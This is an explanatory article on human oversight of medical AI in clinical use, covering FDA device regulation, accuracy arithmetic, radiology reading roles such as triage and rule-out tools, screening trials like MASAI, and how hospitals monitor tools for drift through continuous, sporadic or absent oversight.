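# Human Oversight of Medical AI in Use: Continuous, Sporadic or Absent

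## Medical AI in clinical use and who is responsible for it

Medical artificial intelligence is software that applies patterns learned from data to a clinical task, such as marking a possible tumour on a mammogram or moving a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's worklist. Human oversight means that people check whether the tool works as it should once it is in use, and can correct, restrict or stop it. They may check every output, a sample or none. How much checking is enough depends on what the maker sold the tool to do, how often it misses disease or raises false alarms, and whether anyone could notice if those error rates changed.

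### What makes software a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it meets the definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the agency reproduces in its guide for manufacturers, *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. The part most relevant to software covers any article intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease. It applies regardless of how the software works. A neural network and a table of hand-written rules are both devices if their makers intend them to diagnose pneumonia, and neither is a device if it only schedules appointments. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a program that transcribes clinical notes, which would probably fall outside the FDA's remit until it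 began to produce diagnostic output.

A product's legal status therefore depends mostly on its maker's purpose. The FDA uses "intended use" for the general purpose of a device and "indications for use" for the specific disease and patients. The federal rule on the *Meaning of intended uses*, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), ties intent to outward evidence such as labels, advertising, sales talk and the design of the product. A disclaimer in small print may not protect a firm whose salespeople contradict it.

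A device's intended use helps determine its risk class, its route to market and the evidence the maker must supply. It also gives anyone who later monitors the device a standard to measure it against. But it does not bind clinicians in the same way. Under the eCFR rule, a firm does not take on a new intended use merely because it knows that clinicians use its authorised device for something else. A radiology department might run a tool authorised for adults on the scans of fifteen-year-olds, and the maker's evidence would not show how well it works for that age group.

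Congress has also excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains the conditions for exclusion, and a program must meet all four. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern such as a heart tracing. It must also work with medical information about a patient or with material such as clinical guidelines, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software. Image analysis therefore remains regulated, even if the image was not originally taken for a medical purpose, while some text-based advice tools are exempt. Their exemption rests partly on the assumption that clinicians will weigh each recommendation on its merits, and whether busy clinicians do so is an empirical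 question.

### How many tools the FDA has authorised

In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, about 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154. IntuitionLabs, a life-sciences consultancy, gives the same total in its *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) and dates the latest decision on the list to 29 June 2026. The earliest entries date from 1995, but 335 of the devices received their authorisation in 2025 alone.

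Mesko found that nearly all of these devices, 1,553, went through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Another 40 took the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, and 21 went through premarket approval, the most demanding process, which the FDA reserves for high-risk devices.

The total is a rough guide to how much AI clinicians use. On its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. The list leaves out the exempt decision-support software, and an entry shows only that a firm may sell a device, not how many hospitals use it. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.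 The FDA was still looking for ways to label such devices.

### How often a tool is wrong

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. The prevalence, the share of people with the disease, is 1%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool correctly clears. With both at 90%, the results look like this:

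| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Tool clears | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool finds 90 people, misses 10 and wrongly flags 990. Only one flag in twelve is correct, which surprises most people who hear that the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. When a disease is uncommon, far more of the people tested are healthy, so there are more chances for false alarms. Knowable Magazine made the same point about radiology in a 2026 article. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the same tool finds 900 of 1,000 cases and raises 900 false alarms, so half of its flags are correct.

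Overall accuracy is a poor summary of a tool's performance. The tool in the table is correct for 9,000 of 10,000 people. A tool that cleared everyone without examining them would be correct for 9,900 but would find no disease.

Filling in each cell of the table also requires knowing who is really ill. That knowledge comes from the reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the true answer, such as a biopsy, a period of follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. In ordinary care, people whom the tool flags usually have further tests, so the 990 false alarms tend to come to light fairly soon. But those it clears usually go home, and some of the 10 misses among the 8,920 negative results come to light a year or more later, when a patient returns with symptoms, perhaps to a different hospital.

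### Evidence before and after sale

Before sale, the maker tests the software on past cases, ideally from hospitals not involved in training the tool, and obtains a reference standard for each case. If the tool is meant to assist clinicians, the FDA generally expects a further study in which clinicians interpret cases with its help. Makers often add extra diseased cases because a natural sample would have to be very large to include enough cases of a rare disease. These additions raise the share of flags that are correct, though they do not in themselves change sensitivity or specificity. In a test set where half the patients are ill, nine in ten of the example tool's flags would be correct, compared with one in twelve in the screening clinic.

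After a medical AI system is sold, nobody selects the cases it handles or controls the conditions of its use. Patients move in the scanner, have two diseases at once or come from a part of town that the test set hardly covered. The clinician reading the result may be at the end of a night shift. Evidence about performance under these conditions exists only if someone collects it, which the FDA's glossary calls "AI performance monitoring". Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* quotes the definition as regularly gathering and analysing data on a deployed system to evaluate how it performs its intended tasks in real-world settings.

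There is little public evidence that medical AI benefits patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Twelve had posted results, and three had a study that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

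Makers may have tested the other devices without publishing the results. Firms send the FDA information that never becomes public, and the FDA notes that its published summaries omit most of what an application may contain. A tool can also detect disease well even if no one has run an outcome trial. Still, Lunde's count means that for the great majority of devices, a hospital deciding whether to buy has no published trial showing whether patients do better, so its best evidence may come from what it learns after installation.

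### Locked, updated and adaptive tools

A locked tool gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. The updated tool may then give a different answer for the same scan. An adaptive tool learns from new data after deployment and changes its behaviour as a result; the FDA's glossary treats "adaptive model" as a synonym for a model capable of continual learning. The FDA wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI software it had authorised up to then was typically locked. Updates and adaptation raise the question of who should approve a change and on what evidence.

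Even when a tool is locked, its performance can change because of drift, which is a change in inputs, patients or practice. The FDA's glossary has a narrower term, "data drift", which Akin Gump's *FDA Publishes Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* quotes as a change in the input data. A hospital might replace its scanners, or a new referral policy might send it younger patients. If new scanners lowered the specificity of the tool in the table from 90% to 85%, false alarms would rise from 990 to 1,485 per 10,000 people, and 495 more people would be called back unnecessarily.

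### Who can see what

Four parties can monitor a tool in use: its maker, the hospital or clinic that runs it, the individual clinician and the regulator. The law gives them different duties, but a party can do little useful monitoring without access to the relevant facts.

The maker has the training data, the test results and the full application to the FDA, and it knows what changed between versions. If contracts and data connections allow, it can also compare outputs across customers and notice, for example, that the number of flags has doubled at one site but remained steady at the others. It often lacks the reference standard, such as biopsy results or later diagnoses, because these are in patients' records and the maker sees them only if a hospital sends them.

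A hospital holds those records, so it is well placed to link a tool's output to what eventually happened to the patient. It also knows when it bought a new scanner or changed a protocol, and it can watch how its staff respond to the tool. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, described one such check to Knowable Magazine. If a radiologist accepts the AI's result 99 times in 100 and the practice knows the tool is only 95% accurate, she said, "we go talk to that rad". But a single hospital has few cases to judge by. In the screening example it would expect 10 misses in a year of 10,000 patients, and a year with 14 could easily be chance, even if every miss came to light. The hospital also cannot inspect most of the evidence behind the authorisation.

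Individual clinicians can see the patient, the history and the old scan that explains an odd shadow on the new one, which none of the other parties can. They are well placed to catch an absurd result in a particular case, but not to notice a change in the tool's error rate. If a clinician read 50 screening cases a day at 1% prevalence and the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the tool would miss one additional case in every 1,000 people, or about one every twenty working days, and nothing on the screen would identify that case as a miss. Knowing in advance where a tool tends to fail, for instance on scans blurred by movement, helps. Yet Knowable Magazine cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association in which more than a quarter of responding physicians had received no training about AI.

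The regulator can compare applications from competing makers and read material that hospitals never see, but its knowledge of daily use is mostly second-hand. After a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2024, the FDA published a discussion paper in which it asked how to evaluate AI devices in use, including how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Mondaq reports that the agency has indicated it needs wider authority to regulate AI adequately. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices.

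## The reader paradigm and who decides each case

Radiologists call the interpretation of a scan a reading, and the person who does it a reader. A hospital that installs AI has to choose a reader paradigm, which sets what part the software and the clinician each play in deciding a case. Each position in the paradigm, such as second reader or triage tool, is a reading role. The role depends on how the hospital arranges its work, so the same program can assist a radiologist in one hospital and replace one as a reader in another.

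### Six reading roles

Breast screening makes the roles easy to compare because some programmes have two people read every mammogram even without AI. In the programme that *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing each other's verdict. If they disagree, the most experienced screening radiologist looks at both opinions and decides, a step called arbitration.

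Suppose a woman's mammogram shows a small shadow, which is an early cancer, and the AI marks it.

If the tool is a second reader, a radiologist first examines the mammogram unaided and reaches an opinion. Only then do the software's marks appear. The radiologist looks at the shadow again and either recalls the woman for more tests or dismisses the mark, so the radiologist's judgement settles the result. (Confusingly, screening staff also use "second reader" for the second of two radiologists.)

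Software used as a concurrent reader displays its marks from the start, and the radiologist still makes the final decision. Reading the mammogram only once is quicker, but the radiologist never forms an unaided opinion to compare with the software's.

A triage tool changes the order in which a radiologist reads scans, but the radiologist still reads every scan and decides what it shows. For example, if the software detects a possible collapsed lung on a chest X-ray from an emergency department, it might move that film from fortieth in the queue to first. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a simulation in which the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung fell from 80 minutes to 36, although the longest waits could grow unless the hospital added safeguards. In one real deployment, for clots in the lung, the average wait fell from 60 minutes to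 48.

A rule-out tool takes scans out of the radiologists' queue. The hospital sets a threshold, and if a scan scores below it, the software's normal result is final and no radiologist looks at the scan. The mammogram with the shadow scores above the threshold, so two radiologists read it as usual and decide the result. Radiologists in Denmark and Kenya have described a more cautious version to researchers, in which the software picks out normal X-rays and junior colleagues verify them. This is closer to triage because a person still checks each X-ray.

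In a programme with two readers, the software can also replace one of them. If the remaining radiologist overlooks a shadow that the software flags, a human arbitrator decides. When the radiologist and the software agree, their verdict stands. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of this arrangement, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) was 1.00 to 1.09.

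One more cautious variant counts the software as the second reader only if its result matches the first reader's. Otherwise, a second radiologist reads the mammogram. When researchers simulated this on more than 280,000 mammograms, up to 87% of the second human readings became unnecessary. Another variant keeps both radiologists and runs the software afterwards, and an arbitrator reviews any mammogram that the radiologists cleared but the software flagged. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that a prospective study of this arrangement found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

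Finally, an autonomous reader issues the result by itself for every scan it handles. The mark on the shadow leads to a recall letter without any clinician judging the scan. ScreenTrustCAD also compared AI alone with two radiologists, and the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers (0.93 to 1.04).

The roles differ most when the software misses the shadow:

| Reading role | Who can still find the cancer at this screening |
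|---|---|
| Second reader | The radiologist, who has already looked unaided |
| Concurrent reader | The radiologist, though the lack of a mark may be falsely reassuring |
| Triage tool | The radiologist, perhaps later than without the tool |
| Rule-out tool | Nobody, if the score is below the threshold |
| Replacement for one of two readers | The one remaining radiologist |
| Autonomous reader | Nobody |

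### What a reader study measures

A test on past cases measures the tool's own sensitivity and specificity, which matter if it will work alone. But if a radiologist makes the final decision, the hospital needs to know how accurate the radiologist is with the tool's help, which can be very different from the tool's accuracy alone.

In a hypothetical set of 100 mammograms with cancer, a radiologist working alone finds 70. The software alone finds 80, including 20 of the 30 that the radiologist missed. With the software's sensitivity unchanged at 80%, a radiologist using it would find 90 cancers by accepting every correct mark and keeping every correct finding of their own. A radiologist who dismissed half of the 20 helpful marks as false alarms would find 80, or 75 if they also dropped five correct findings because the software had not marked them.

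Researchers measure the combined performance of radiologist and tool with a multi-reader multi-case study. They collect scans with known answers and have several radiologists read them with and without the tool. They usually leave a washout period of some weeks between the two sessions so that readers forget the cases. They calculate each reader's accuracy in both conditions and average the change across readers. The study needs several readers because one radiologist may be unusually good or unusually trusting of the tool, and it needs many cases because a small set may happen to suit the tool.

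In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), Zhao, Packer and colleagues at Oxford found 34 studies of this kind on cancer and could pool the results of 23. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%. Among 100 people with cancer and 100 without, that would mean 12 more cancers found and five fewer false alarms.

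Even so, the overall difference was not statistically significant. The studies covered many cancers and types of scan, so the averages have wide margins of error. Only two of the 34 studies reported the uncertainty around the change itself, so the reviewers had to compare two imprecise averages. A paired analysis, which compares each reader with themselves, might have given a clearer answer in either direction.

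The design of the studies is a bigger worry. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of them, mostly because of the order of the sessions. The session with AI often came second, when readers might have remembered the scans. But memory probably does not explain most of the gain, because sensitivity still rose from 61% to 74% when the reviewers left out seven studies with no washout or no information about order. In four studies, readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and revised their answer with no gap between the steps. This makes the results harder to interpret, but it is also how a second reader works in a clinic.

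The choice of cases is harder to set aside. On average, about 49% of the people in these studies had cancer, whereas standard reading in a Swedish screening programme finds about five cancers per 1,000 women. One study used 52 cancers of the oesophagus that every radiologist at the hospital had originally missed. A radiologist who expects cancer in every other scan may read the scans and treat the software's marks differently from one who expects it rarely.

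Results also depend on who the readers are. With AI, sensitivity rose from 62% to 77% among readers with less than five years' experience and from 77% to 85% among those with ten years or more, though some of these groups contained a single reader. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a larger study of prostate scans, in which 61 readers from 17 countries already found 94.3% of significant cancers at the usual threshold without AI, and 96.8% with it.

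### MASAI: one reader or two

None of the Oxford team's 34 studies used mammograms, but the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomised trial did, in ordinary screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with the help of Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

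Transpara scores the suspicious areas in a mammogram and turns the highest score into an overall risk from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* explains that the company calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of mammograms fall at each number, with 1 to 7 counting as low risk and 10 as elevated. In MASAI, the risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers use "triage" to mean deciding the number of readers, not their order of work.

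A radiologist therefore made every decision to recall or clear a woman, but the software influenced how many radiologists read her mammogram. If the software underrates the mammogram with the shadow, it leaves the shadow unmarked, and a second radiologist may not read the mammogram.

Overall, that did not lead to fewer cancers being found. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group, so about 770 in each group had further tests but did not have cancer. The AI group needed 61,248 readings and the control group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2%, or about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. This reduction is in readings,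 not hours, so the time saved could be larger or smaller.

Finding more cancers does not always benefit women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Detecting more of these still raises a programme's detection rate and measured sensitivity. Most of the additional cancers in MASAI were invasive, which is encouraging, but 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. About half of those 23 were high-grade.

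A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final figures of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The interval excludes an increase of 20%, the margin the researchers had set in advance, so they could call AI-supported screening non-inferior.

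The trial in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* did not prove the announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". Screening missed 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance among more than 100,000 women. The evidence for a gain in sensitivity is stronger. Screening caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) in the AI group and 262 of 355 (73.8%) in the control group, with specificity at 98.5% in both. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones.

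MASAI changed two things at once, so its results do not show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest mammograms to two people. A hospital also cannot assume that the figures apply to AI in another role. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD and with AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist reads each mammogram with AI support. It reports a combined detection ratio of 1.13 but advises against using it, because the three trials addressed different questions.

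The same software can be used in different roles. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that Transpara's maker intends it as a concurrent reading aid, while *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in Germany where radiologists tried it as a third reader. A hospital that wants to copy MASAI would need to check that the version it buys is authorised for that use.

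### Grading autonomy and dividing the work

Classifying AI by its reading role works for scans, but it helps little with a chatbot or a program that adjusts insulin. Bitterman and colleagues proposed a more general scale. The Harvard summary *Defining autonomy in medical AI* describes it as a risk-based model for regulation and clinical evaluation. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, used the scale to sort 65 randomised trials of medical AI, two of which were reported in too little detail to classify.

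| Level | What the AI does | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Data presentation | Highlights areas for a clinician to review | 27 |
| Clinical decision support | Calculates a risk score, which a clinician interprets | 14 |
| Conditional automation | Acts by itself, with a clinician as backup | 6 |
| High automation | Acts by itself, with no clinician to back it up or validate its output | 16 |
| Full automation | Does the same across all populations or systems | 0 |

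In the table, 16 of the 65 trials had high automation. But the trials included exercise coaching, mental health chatbots and reminders to visit the dentist, so this does not mean that software was reading a quarter of scans alone.

Second and concurrent readers belong at the first two levels of the scale, and an autonomous reader belongs at the fourth. A rule-out tool is at the fourth level for the scans it clears and may have no part in reading the others. MASAI is harder to place. Its marks are data presentation and its score is a form of decision support, but the score also removed a second radiologist from most readings. The scale has no level for that because it covers whether a clinician oversees the software, not how many do.

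In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in an editorial for a clearer division of labour between radiologists and AI. Radiologists, Rajpurkar said, "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes the three models they propose. AI can go first, for instance by summarising the patient's records before a radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first and leave the software to draft the report. Or the department can allocate cases by difficulty, giving some to AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both together. A trauma centre might have AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and the radiologist go first when teaching residents.

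They favour dividing the work because clinicians who share a task with software may ignore it or accept its errors. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes their concern about these problems, "automation neglect and automation bias". The opposing argument is that people and software tend to make different mistakes, so each could catch the other's. A tired radiologist might overlook something obvious, for example, while software might make errors on an unfamiliar kind of patient. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* takes this view and considers final supervision by a radiologist indispensable, though it too favours clearly defined roles.

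The disagreement is therefore about whether clinicians can tell a good mark from a bad one often enough to make the second opinion worthwhile. The Oxford figures suggest that they often can, at least in a laboratory. Topol himself said it was too early for a definitive assessment, and he and Rajpurkar want pilot programmes to test their models in clinics. The allocation model needs the most evidence, because in one version AI clears normal scans alone. A reader study could not show whether that was safe, since it measures what radiologists do with the software's help, and no radiologist would see these scans.

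### What a reading role leaves open

The MASAI workflow specifies how many people must read each mammogram and who decides on a recall, but it does not require anyone to record the cancers that the software and the radiologist both missed. In the trial, researchers did this through a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, and later by following the participants for two years to count interval cancers. A hospital that adopts the workflow gets the risk scores but not the follow-up, unless it assigns someone to do it.

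The hospital may also lose a check it already had. When two radiologists read every mammogram independently, their disagreements go to arbitration and leave a record of what one of them may have overlooked. If only one radiologist reads most mammograms, the hospital has far fewer disagreements to learn from.

How often a department checks the software for errors is also a separate choice. It could compare the software's marks with biopsy results every week, once a year or only after a complaint, and the tool would still be a concurrent reader. Whoever makes the comparison has to know which version of the software produced each result. Even among the research trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed, only 20% stated the version.

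If false alarms doubled in the week after an update, a radiologist could overrule the software on one mammogram after another. The hospital has to write separate rules on whether that radiologist could also have it switched off, or would need the head of department or the maker to agree.

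## How oversight differs from the reader paradigm

A reading role determines whose judgement counts for one patient. Oversight covers whether the tool still works as it should, and who can correct, restrict or stop it if it does not. People easily confuse the two because the same radiologist often takes part in both.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into two layers, using the example of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans. In the task layer, a radiologist or emergency doctor reviews the software's flags and makes the diagnosis. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits those decisions and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. Oversight on this definition is deliberate, so a hospital has to assign someone to it, and it includes intervening as well as monitoring. The layers consist of roles, so one person can work in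 both, as a radiologist does when overruling a wrong flag and also reporting a run of wrong flags.

### Four questions about any check

Four questions show what a check can achieve. The first is what people check. In a case review, they look at one output for one patient, such as a flag on last night's CT scan. In a system review, they look at the tool's performance over many patients, such as the share of bleeds it flagged last quarter.

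The timing of oversight also matters, because a check before the report goes out can protect the patient in question, while a quarterly audit mostly protects future patients.

People also need a reference standard to check the AI's output against. A clinician's opinion is the quickest to obtain, but it can be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the human abstractors disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A hospital that counted every disagreement as an AI error would have estimated the tool's error rate at about twice its true value.

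Finally, oversight depends on what a person can do about a problem. In the CT example, the radiologist can change one report, a governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and notify the vendor. Someone who watches a dashboard but can neither take any of these actions nor report a problem to anyone is not overseeing the tool.

Oversight can be continuous, sporadic or absent. Under continuous oversight, a qualified person checks every output before or soon after it takes effect, usually against their own judgement, and can correct it. Under sporadic oversight, people check a sample of outputs, or review performance at intervals or after an alarm. They can often use a better reference standard, such as biopsy results, and they can change how the hospital uses the tool. Oversight is absent if nobody checks individual outputs or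 overall performance, even if someone has the authority to switch the tool off.

A tool can be under continuous and sporadic oversight at once. In the MASAI trial, radiologists read every mammogram while researchers separately counted the cancers that screening had missed.

### Is reading every case enough?

Many radiologists would say that they already oversee a tool if they check every output. Some of the literature also counts this checking as oversight. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, uses "human-in-the-loop oversight" to mean professionals reviewing outputs and correcting them before they affect care. Gaube and colleagues, although they divide oversight into layers, also count a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as providing real-time oversight.

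For a patient whose bleed the software missed, a radiologist who looks at the scan is more useful than any audit. But as the screening example shows, one clinician can hardly notice a change in the tool's error rate.

Suppose a radiologist sees 20 patients a month who have the disease. The radiologist should expect the tool to miss two of them if its sensitivity is 90%, and four if it has fallen to 80%. Monthly counts can easily vary by that much through chance. At 90% sensitivity, the tool would miss four or more patients in about one month in eight, even with nothing wrong. At 80%, it would miss two or fewer in about one month in five, and the radiologist would have no reason to worry.

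If ten such radiologists pool their records, they have 200 patients with the disease each month and should expect 20 misses at the higher sensitivity or 40 at the lower one. A count of 30 or more would occur in fewer than 2% of months in the first case and in about 97% in the second. The individual records already contain this information, but someone has to collect it, and no reading role includes that job.

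The example is also generous to the radiologist, because it assumes that they notice every miss, even when they overlooked the same cancer themselves.

A person can check an AI tool's output without leaving a formal record. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe 17 imaging tools that the Mayo Clinic built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. A person reviews the output of all 17. For four, radiologists can click to accept the result, reject it or send it for rework, which leaves a record. For another four, imaging specialists correct the outlines that the software draws. For the remaining nine, staff look at the output but the system captures no formal response, though anyone who finds an error can report it to the IT department.

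Two of these tools stopped running. One stopped because staff had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the routing software no longer recognised those scans. A change in the clinic's technical architecture disconnected the other. The monitoring team noticed both failures from a weekly count of runs, whereas a clinician who checks every output would have had no outputs to review.

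A check on every case can also become a check in name only. BoneXpert is a program that estimates the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology* reports a survey in which 39 radiologists (40%) said they never overruled it, although they could have chosen "less than 5% of cases". BoneXpert rejects images it cannot interpret, so perhaps there was little to overrule. But radiologists who had stopped looking closely would give the same answer. Poursoltan and colleagues likewise note that when clinicians barely edit AI-drafted text, the drafts may be accurate or the clinicians may not be reading them carefully. To find out which, someone has to compare the output with an independent reference standard.

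Hospitals do not reliably do this. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, based on interviews with 16 radiologists, found few departments with robust monitoring. Periodic manual reviews were popular, and statistical methods were rare. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common the problem is, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* similarly reports that hospitals often depend on informal feedback from users. The Royal College of Radiologists now gives British departments step-by-step instructions for monitoring in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which suggests that reading every scan is not enough.

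### Roles and oversight side by side

If reading role and oversight are separate choices, a hospital should be able to combine almost any role with any form of oversight. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Reading role | Continuous | Sporadic | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second or concurrent reader | The radiologist judges every mark before signing the report | A colleague compares a sample of marks with biopsy results | Radiologists click past the marks, and nobody reviews them later |
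| Triage tool | The radiologist records whether each scan's priority was right | The department compares a month of flags with the final reports | Radiologists read every scan, but nobody looks at the flags |
| Rule-out tool | A radiologist looks at every cleared scan the next day | A radiologist reads a random sample of cleared scans | Cleared scans go straight to the archive |
| Autonomous reader | A clinician checks every result soon after the patient receives it | An expert grades a weekly sample | The tool issues results until someone complains |

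The reader paradigm and the form of oversight are not completely independent. With a concurrent reader, a clinician already sees every output, so continuous oversight adds little work. With a rule-out tool or an autonomous reader, continuous oversight takes up most of the labour that the hospital hoped to save. If somebody checks every result the next morning, the tool has acted alone only overnight. The tool's role therefore affects how much work each form of oversight requires, but it does not determine which form a hospital has, as three harder examples show.

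If nobody logs or reviews a triage tool's flags, oversight of the tool is absent, even when a radiologist reads every scan. Consider software that moves suspected brain bleeds to the top of the worklist. The radiologist checks the scan, but the tool's output is the scan's place in the queue. If the software fails to flag a bleed, the radiologist may diagnose it correctly an hour late and sign the report, and nobody records that the patient waited because of the tool. Adding a field to the report for whether the priority was right would provide some oversight, though only after the delay had happened.

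A camera in a diabetes clinic photographs the retina, and software tells the patient whether to see a specialist. The tool is autonomous because no doctor looks at the image first. It is also under sporadic oversight, since an ophthalmologist grades a random sample every week and the clinic can withdraw the camera if the results are poor. By the time the ophthalmologist finds an error, the patient has gone home with the wrong result, so the clinic also needs a way to call people back.

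A screening programme in India checked its AI by sampling. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ARDA, a system from Google and its sister company Verily that screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. About once a quarter, the team drew roughly 400 images at random, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. Across 4,537 images from 45 sites, ARDA's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

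Doctors' involvement varied by site. In the large hospitals, ophthalmologists always did a full examination. At local vision centres, an ophthalmologist reviewed each case remotely. At the diabetes clinics, patients had only the photograph and ARDA's grade. The same audit covered all three arrangements, which would be hard to describe if oversight meant the same thing as the reading role.

The audit analysed only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably excluded some of the hardest. It included only 146 images of severe disease from four and a half years, or about eight a quarter, so a single quarter's sample could have revealed a collapse in sensitivity but not a modest fall.

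Many laboratories send out blood results that no person has looked at. In autoverification, software checks each result against a set of rules and releases it if it passes. The rules are mostly fixed thresholds written by laboratory staff, so autoverification is not usually AI, but it raises the same question about oversight.

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes how auto-verification works at a university hospital in Turkey. The software holds a result back if it falls outside set limits, differs too much from the patient's previous result within 90 days, or contradicts another result. For example, direct bilirubin cannot exceed total bilirubin because it is part of that total. A specialist then examines the held result and can see which rule stopped it. The software released 71% of results without a specialist's review and shortened the median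 wait by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones.

Those 71% had no case review but a good deal of system review. The laboratory evaluated about 1.3 million results before the rules were fully in use. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) advises Croatian laboratories to appoint a team that monitors the system daily and to be able to stop real-time release at any moment. It also advises staff to retest the rules after any change to them or to the laboratory's methods, and at least once a year. In the United States, the College of American Pathologists requires the laboratories it accredits to keep a record of their current rules (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021, *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*). *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes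 a system that makes 1.1 million judgements a day, and notes that accreditation standards require a working test before use.

On paper, this routine is stricter than what most of the 16 interviewed radiologists described for their imaging tools. But AI might not clear mammograms as safely under the same routine. A laboratory regularly runs control samples with known values through its analysers, and the software stops releasing results if the readings are off. The laboratory therefore has a reference standard within hours, whereas a breast screening programme may have to wait two years to learn which cancers it missed.

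### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on this subject uses the phrase "human in the loop" instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation the human must prevent harm, in autonomous weapons the human must authorise an attack, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that developers use to train the model. A radiologist who accepts an AI's mark on a scan could be preventing harm, authorising an action and supplying feedback with one click, so the phrase is vague about the human's role.

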